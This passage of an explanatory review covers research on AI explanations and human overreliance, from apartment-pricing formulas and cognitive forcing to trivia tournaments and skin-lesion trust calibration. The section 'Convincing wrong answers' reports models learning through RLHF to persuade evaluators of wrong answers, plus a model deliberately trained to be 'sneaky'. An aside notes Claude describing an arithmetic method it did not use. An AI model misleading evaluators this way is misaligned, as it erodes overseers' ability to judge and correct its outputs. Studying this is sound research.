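A defender of explanations could object that the highlighted words came from LIME, which may misdescribe the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing some participants the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple formula that, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but on the ordinary apartments everyone saw the same predictions.

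People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact version, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula was a completely faithful explanation and the fault was visible on their screen.

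Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected its mistakes better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimates first.

This result shows that a readable model can leave its users worse at noticing errors. It doesn't undermine Rudin's case for readable models, which was partly that defendants could contest their scores. A defendant's lawyer can spend days on a single score, whereas these participants priced a dozen apartments for a small fixed fee.

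### Getting people to check

If people overlook faults because they don't think about each case, making them think might help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The researchers call these designs "cognitive forcing". The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to remove:

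| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its explanation followed the AI 64% of the time, and forcing reduced this to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions than either group.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that it also led people to reject some correct advice. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and about 67% with it, by a rough calculation from the table. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The designs seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort the most, so a hospital that adopted them might get uneven results.

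Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefits, and that overreliance is not an unavoidable human bias. They had people find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI, and varied how much effort checking took and how much a right answer was worth. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of these conditions.

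Suppose, for example, that a right answer is worth 50 cents to someone and the AI is right 80% of the time. Checking would correct the other 20%, an average gain of 10 cents per case. If the person values the effort of checking at 15 cents, it makes sense to accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort to 5 cents makes checking worthwhile. But if the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would gain only 1 cent per case, and few people would bother even with the explanation.

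People may therefore check less as systems improve. A hospital could counter this by making errors matter more to its staff, but it couldn't easily reduce the effort of checking an unfamiliar reason.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. The combination did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

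The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because most came from experiments that never tested the AI by itself.

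They also found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. Explanations may help people judge advice, but people could also improve by accepting more advice whether or not it is right, as in the example where the score rose from 68 to 74. The researchers don't report a similar link when people working with AI are compared with the better of the person and the AI alone. They treat the link they found as exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

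### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that the results are so poor because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the answer is correct, and most explanations don't. The paper also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

The theory fits the experiments well. Anyone can trace a suggested path through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. Highlighted words don't prove that a beer review is positive, so people still have to read the review. A formula shows how a model priced an apartment, but not whether the price is right.

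An explanation can also help people check an answer without telling them how the AI reached it. Claude wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which isn't the method it used, but a reader can still follow the explanation to confirm that the sum is 95. The apartment formula was faithful to how the model made its predictions, but it gave people no such way to check them.

If the theory is right, explaining an alien reason will rarely help the person who has to decide. A faithful map of the diaphragm would show the doctor where the network had found a pattern, but not whether the patient had COVID-19. The map would help only if the doctor also had a certificate, or evidence from outside the system, that the pattern was a sign of disease. A Lean proof can be that certificate for a mathematical result, but the closest equivalent for a diagnosis is usually another test, which the doctor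 could order without seeing the map.

But the theory seems too strong, because an explanation can be useful by exposing a bad reason. If the map highlights the side marker, the doctor still doesn't know whether the patient is ill, but does know that the flag is worthless as evidence. Fok distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person's choice was sensible given what they could know at the time. A doctor who ignores a flag based on a side marker has acted sensibly, even if the patient turns out to have COVID-19.

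This exception gives little help with alien reasons, though, because people can't recognise the bad ones.

### Sources, contradictions and clues

Studies of language models offer some support for the theory. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation could also reduce reliance on wrong answers.

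Sources and contradictions both give people something to check. A reader can open a source and see whether it supports the claim, and can tell that two contradictory statements aren't both true without knowing which is false. Contradictions might therefore expose some bad arguments even when the ideas are unfamiliar. Sources would help less, because nobody has published anything about a pattern that only the system has found.

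In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how people who know their subject well rely on AI. They organised trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, each human team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations before deciding what to submit. This produced 1,440 decisions.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always chose the better of the two AI answers would have scored only 77.6%. The teams' result is much better than the average in the meta-analyses, perhaps because the question writers deliberately chose topics on which people and AI have different weaknesses.

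When the players and the AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the model's confidence was close to guessing. Players most often changed an answer because their AI teammates agreed with each other. The players cited explanations in only 4.4% of decisions.

Gor and colleagues then compared the features of explanations that predicted right answers with those that predicted players' choices. The best predictors of a right answer included a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question in wording. The only feature that ranked highly for both right answers and players' choices was whether the explanation tied its answer to evidence such as the clues in the question.

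In one round, an AI teammate supported a team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team switched to a different answer that a second AI gave with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they were right to switch. The study is correlational, so better agents might just have cited more evidence. If citing clues does help, it's probably because trivia players know what the clues mean.

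### Warnings and experience

People could also learn when to rely on a system from warnings about its faults or from using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who rated a system's predictions about skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 cases, with a score for the chance of melanoma, a score for the reliability of the prediction, and a saliency map.

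Before starting, one group of participants saw no example predictions, one saw confident ones, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. The researchers measured calibration by comparing people's ratings with how well the system had done on the cases they saw.

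Only the warning reliably changed people's ratings of individual cases, and nothing reliably changed their answers to a general questionnaire about trust. The warning's effect was also inconsistent across measures of the system's performance. Which cases a person saw mattered much more than what the researchers had told them beforehand. People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

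That last result isn't surprising, because the researchers didn't reveal the true diagnoses. In the trivia tournaments, teams could see how their AI teammates were doing, and their success rate at picking the right answer when the two AIs disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Doctors are often in a situation closer to the skin-lesion study, since they may learn the outcome months later or never.

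Ventura and colleagues also measured what people said rather than what they did. Someone might rate their trust in a prediction at 70 out of 100 and still act on it every time. Participants hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and estimating its accuracy, so the ratings may not have measured trust separately from guesses about accuracy.

### Convincing wrong answers

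The explanations discussed so far persuaded people unintentionally. Training can make the problem worse if it rewards a model for being convincing. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for giving answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Nobody intended this, but evaluators who are persuaded by a wrong answer approve of it as they would a right one.

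The researchers also tried rewarding models only for correct answers to questions, or for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark even correct answers as "unsure", whereas the reward discussed earlier had made wrong answers look right.

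Nobody seems to have repeated this study independently yet. Kirchner and colleagues' results are consistent with its findings, since their model's solutions became harder to follow when they rewarded only correct answers. But they deliberately trained their "sneaky" model to deceive, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary training has that effect.

In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. The style of a paper could therefore warn a referee before they found an error in it. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, because its arguments always look convincing.

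A reader who judged a proof by its style might also reject a correct one that was badly written. Tao proposes requiring AI systems to write their arguments in a formally verified language. This would in principle solve most of the problem, but doctors and parole boards have no equivalent way to check an AI's arguments.

### Whether trust is the right target

Most of these studies assume the aim is to match people's trust to how trustworthy the system is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this aim suits only problems with known options and a known right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI recommends the left path for the true reason that it is shorter. The hiker takes that path, which has no trees for shelter, slips in the rain and suffers a head injury.

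A typical experiment would count the hiker's trust as appropriate reliance because the advice was correct. But perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals and options, as well as choose between those options. They accept that judging a decision by how someone made it is hard, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after the injury.

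A supporter of the usual approach could reply that the hiker should have asked which path was safest. Benk and Sokol think this kind of question often has no knowable answer. They add that advice may change what a person wants, which would change the standard for judging the advice.

Their argument matters more when a decision depends on someone's values. A patient either has COVID-19 or doesn't, so researchers can sensibly measure whether a doctor accepts an AI's correct flags and rejects its wrong ones. But whether to have chemotherapy depends partly on what the patient values, so a high score for appropriate reliance might mean only that patients agreed with whatever the researchers counted as correct.

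Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, give a different reason for not making trust the goal. They define trust as a feeling of confidence, and reliance as practical dependence on a system because its results have held up. Instead of explaining each decision to users, they would have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it. Users would then not have to judge decisions from explanations, which they do badly. But there may be no established knowledge about an unfamiliar pattern, and the experts would then have only the system's record to judge by.

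### Reasons that people don't already know

Nearly all these experiments used tasks where people already understand the relevant reasons. Participants knew what makes a beer review positive, that a one-bedroom apartment rarely needs three bathrooms, and which foods contain a lot of carbohydrate, but they often failed to notice bad advice. They would presumably do no better if the AI's reasons differed from human ones, but none of these experiments tested that.

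The skin-lesion study came closest, since most participants couldn't have diagnosed the lesions themselves. The researchers also told everyone that AI and people may use very different methods, and that this doesn't affect whether the predictions are valid. Since every group heard this statement, the study can't show whether it changed anyone's trust. The statement also leaves out that people may be less able to check a valid prediction if they don't recognise the method behind it.

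Researchers could test how people respond to alien reasons by inventing a disease. They would draw pictures with two unfamiliar patterns, one that really indicates the disease and one that comes only from the camera. Half the participants would get advice from a system that relies on the first pattern, and half from a system that relies on the second. Both systems would give faithful explanations and have the same record so far. Participants would have no basis for trusting one more than the other, so if explanations made them accept more advice from both, the explanations would be persuading them without improving their judgement. The researchers could then give some participants results from a second camera, to see whether they use that evidence.

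Researchers would also need to test separately whether explanations teach people something they can use without the system. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) distinguishes these explanations from ones that help someone decide when to rely on a system. In one experiment it describes, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. Those who saw how a different input would have changed the result were right on 63.6% of new cases, compared with 59.0% for those who saw no explanation. Radiologists who learned a new sign of disease might gain more, but they would probably need longer than one experimental session.

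Kenny and colleagues also propose using AI models in place of human participants to get a cheap first ranking of different kinds of explanation. They assume that the models have learned how people respond to the kind of task being tested. This assumption is doubtful when the explanations give alien reasons, because the models have had hardly any human responses to such reasons to learn from.
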